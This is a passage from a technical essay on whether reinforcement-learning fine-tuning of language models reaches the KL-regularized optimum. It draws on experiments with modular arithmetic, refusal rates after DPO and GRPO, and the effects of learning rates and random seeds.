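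They suggest that a model which has already seen solutions mostly refines them, while one that has not must discover its own. In both cases, the formula predicts a rise on the training questions over the model from which reinforcement learning started. The test questions were new, so the small drop doesn't contradict it. The comparison with the original checkpoints is also inexact, because Bansal and colleagues showed those checkpoints eight worked examples before each question but gave the trained models none. The checkpoints would have done worse without the examples, so the improvement over the true reference model was probably larger than reported.

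### A test on the training problems

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) comes closer to meeting the formula's conditions. Its experiments use a known β and a correct-or-incorrect reward, and they track rewards on the training problems. The task is arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In evaluation problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it sees the result and must find the starting number.

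They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on written solutions to both kinds of problem. One version learned only to reason forward through the steps, another only to reason backward from the result, and a third learned a random mixture of the two. All three solved about 80% of short problems. They then trained each version on longer problems with GRPO at β = 0.05.

| Solutions learned first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
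|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

Forward reasoning suits evaluation problems, and backward reasoning suits inversion problems. The models that knew only one method improved or stayed near perfect on the problems that method suited, but their rewards didn't improve on the other problems.

The forward-only model was close to perfect on evaluation problems, so an overall accuracy of about 60% implies roughly 20% on inversion problems. That is far from π*. At β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by about 485 million, so it would pass almost every time even on a problem that a model solves only by guessing among the 11 symbols. The altered rest point for k3 in the loss would still pass such a problem about 95% of the time.

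The likely reason is that producing only correct guesses requires knowing the answer. A network could in principle memorize the answers to all 1,024 of its training problems, but that didn't happen in these runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the limit came from the network, the length of training or the small number of samples.

The model that could use both methods learned to choose the one suited to each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained it on datasets in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems, and the share of forward solutions rose to similar levels. The full optimum would follow the problem type less strictly. Suppose the model initially uses both methods equally often, and the suitable method succeeds 95% of the time and the unsuitable one 20%. The filtered model would then use the unsuitable method in 17% of its solutions, because some of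 the original successes came from it. On the 90% dataset, about 76% of its solutions would use forward reasoning.

Strict matching makes sense if the network can't learn to use the unsuitable method reliably. Dropping one of two equally likely methods adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of only 0.035 in reward at β = 0.05, and it avoids a method that usually fails. The trained model therefore looks more like the best policy the network can learn than like π*.

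### Checkpoints that look alike and then diverge

The three versions in that experiment began with similar accuracy but ended with very different accuracy. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a less visible case. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy read ordinary web text, and another read safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then received the same instruction and DPO training.

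After instruction training, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on instruction following, general ability and refusal of harmful requests. DPO then lowered both copies' refusal rates by different amounts, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Set of harmful requests | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
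| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The same happened when the copies were trained with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and by 6.1 in the safety copy. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests after DPO, so it kept a general tendency to refuse.

Lu and colleagues call this path dependence, but the divergence after DPO doesn't by itself contradict the formula. Each copy's reference model was its own checkpoint after instruction training, so the two copies had different optima. Models with the same refusal rate can still have different distributions, and therefore different optima. Suppose two models both refuse a request 80% of the time. The first model's complying answers earn 1 more unit of reward than a refusal, while the second model's are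 worse and earn only 0.5 more. At β = 1, the optimum refuses 60% of the time for the first model and 71% for the second.

The GRPO result shows a different limitation. The training prompts were all arithmetic, so both copies lost refusals only because of shared parameters. The formula for the arithmetic prompts can't predict how many refusals each copy lost.

The order of the earlier training also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. After DPO, refusal on AdvBench fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 when it came first. The other two sets showed the same pattern. Exact Bayesian updates would give the same result in either order. However, the reordered training was ordinary pretraining with no KL penalty, so this finding concerns how π₀ forms, not whether later training reaches π*.

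The effect also shrank as the extra text became a smaller part of the model's training. Adding 500 million tokens of it preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, about 3 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The last two figures are either small compared with the variation between runs or close to zero, so the effect may be minor in models with long pretraining.

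To separate the effect of the training path from that of the objective, researchers would have to start runs from different checkpoints and use the same reference model for all of them. Dymetman's trigram runs did this on a very small scale and ended with different policies.

### Learning rates, group sizes and seeds

The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula, so it shouldn't affect a run that has converged. When Lu and colleagues lowered the DPO learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, both copies lost fewer refusals. The starting checkpoint, reference model and preference data were the same, so this is path dependence in the strict sense. The simplest explanation is that the slower runs had not moved as far from the starting checkpoint when training ended.

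Bansal and colleagues ran GRPO with 5 and with 64 responses per question, on easy and hard sets of grade-school problems. The runs with 64 responses learned more from each question but used more computation, and pass@k leveled off at similar values for both group sizes. Similar pass rates don't establish that the policies were the same, but we would expect them if both runs approached a common target.

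The random seed mattered more in some experiments than in others. In the arithmetic task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, all three runs of the model that knew both methods reached at least 95%. Across the three seeds of Lu and colleagues, the standard deviation of the average drop in refusals was below 1 point for both copies under DPO and about 3 points under GRPO.

At early checkpoints, the random seed could affect whether reinforcement learning worked. Bansal and colleagues describe two GRPO runs, both starting from the checkpoint with 4 billion tokens of pretraining, whose training rewards were almost identical throughout. On held-out questions, one run improved greatly at both pass@1 and pass@32, while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. The weaker run's validation reward reached only 10%, all of it for correct formatting. By 10 billion tokens of pretraining,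 this sensitivity to the seed had disappeared.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, similar training rewards usually mean similar values of J, because even a 10-nat difference in divergence changes J by only 0.01. The two runs therefore did about equally well on the objective but produced models that performed very differently on new questions.
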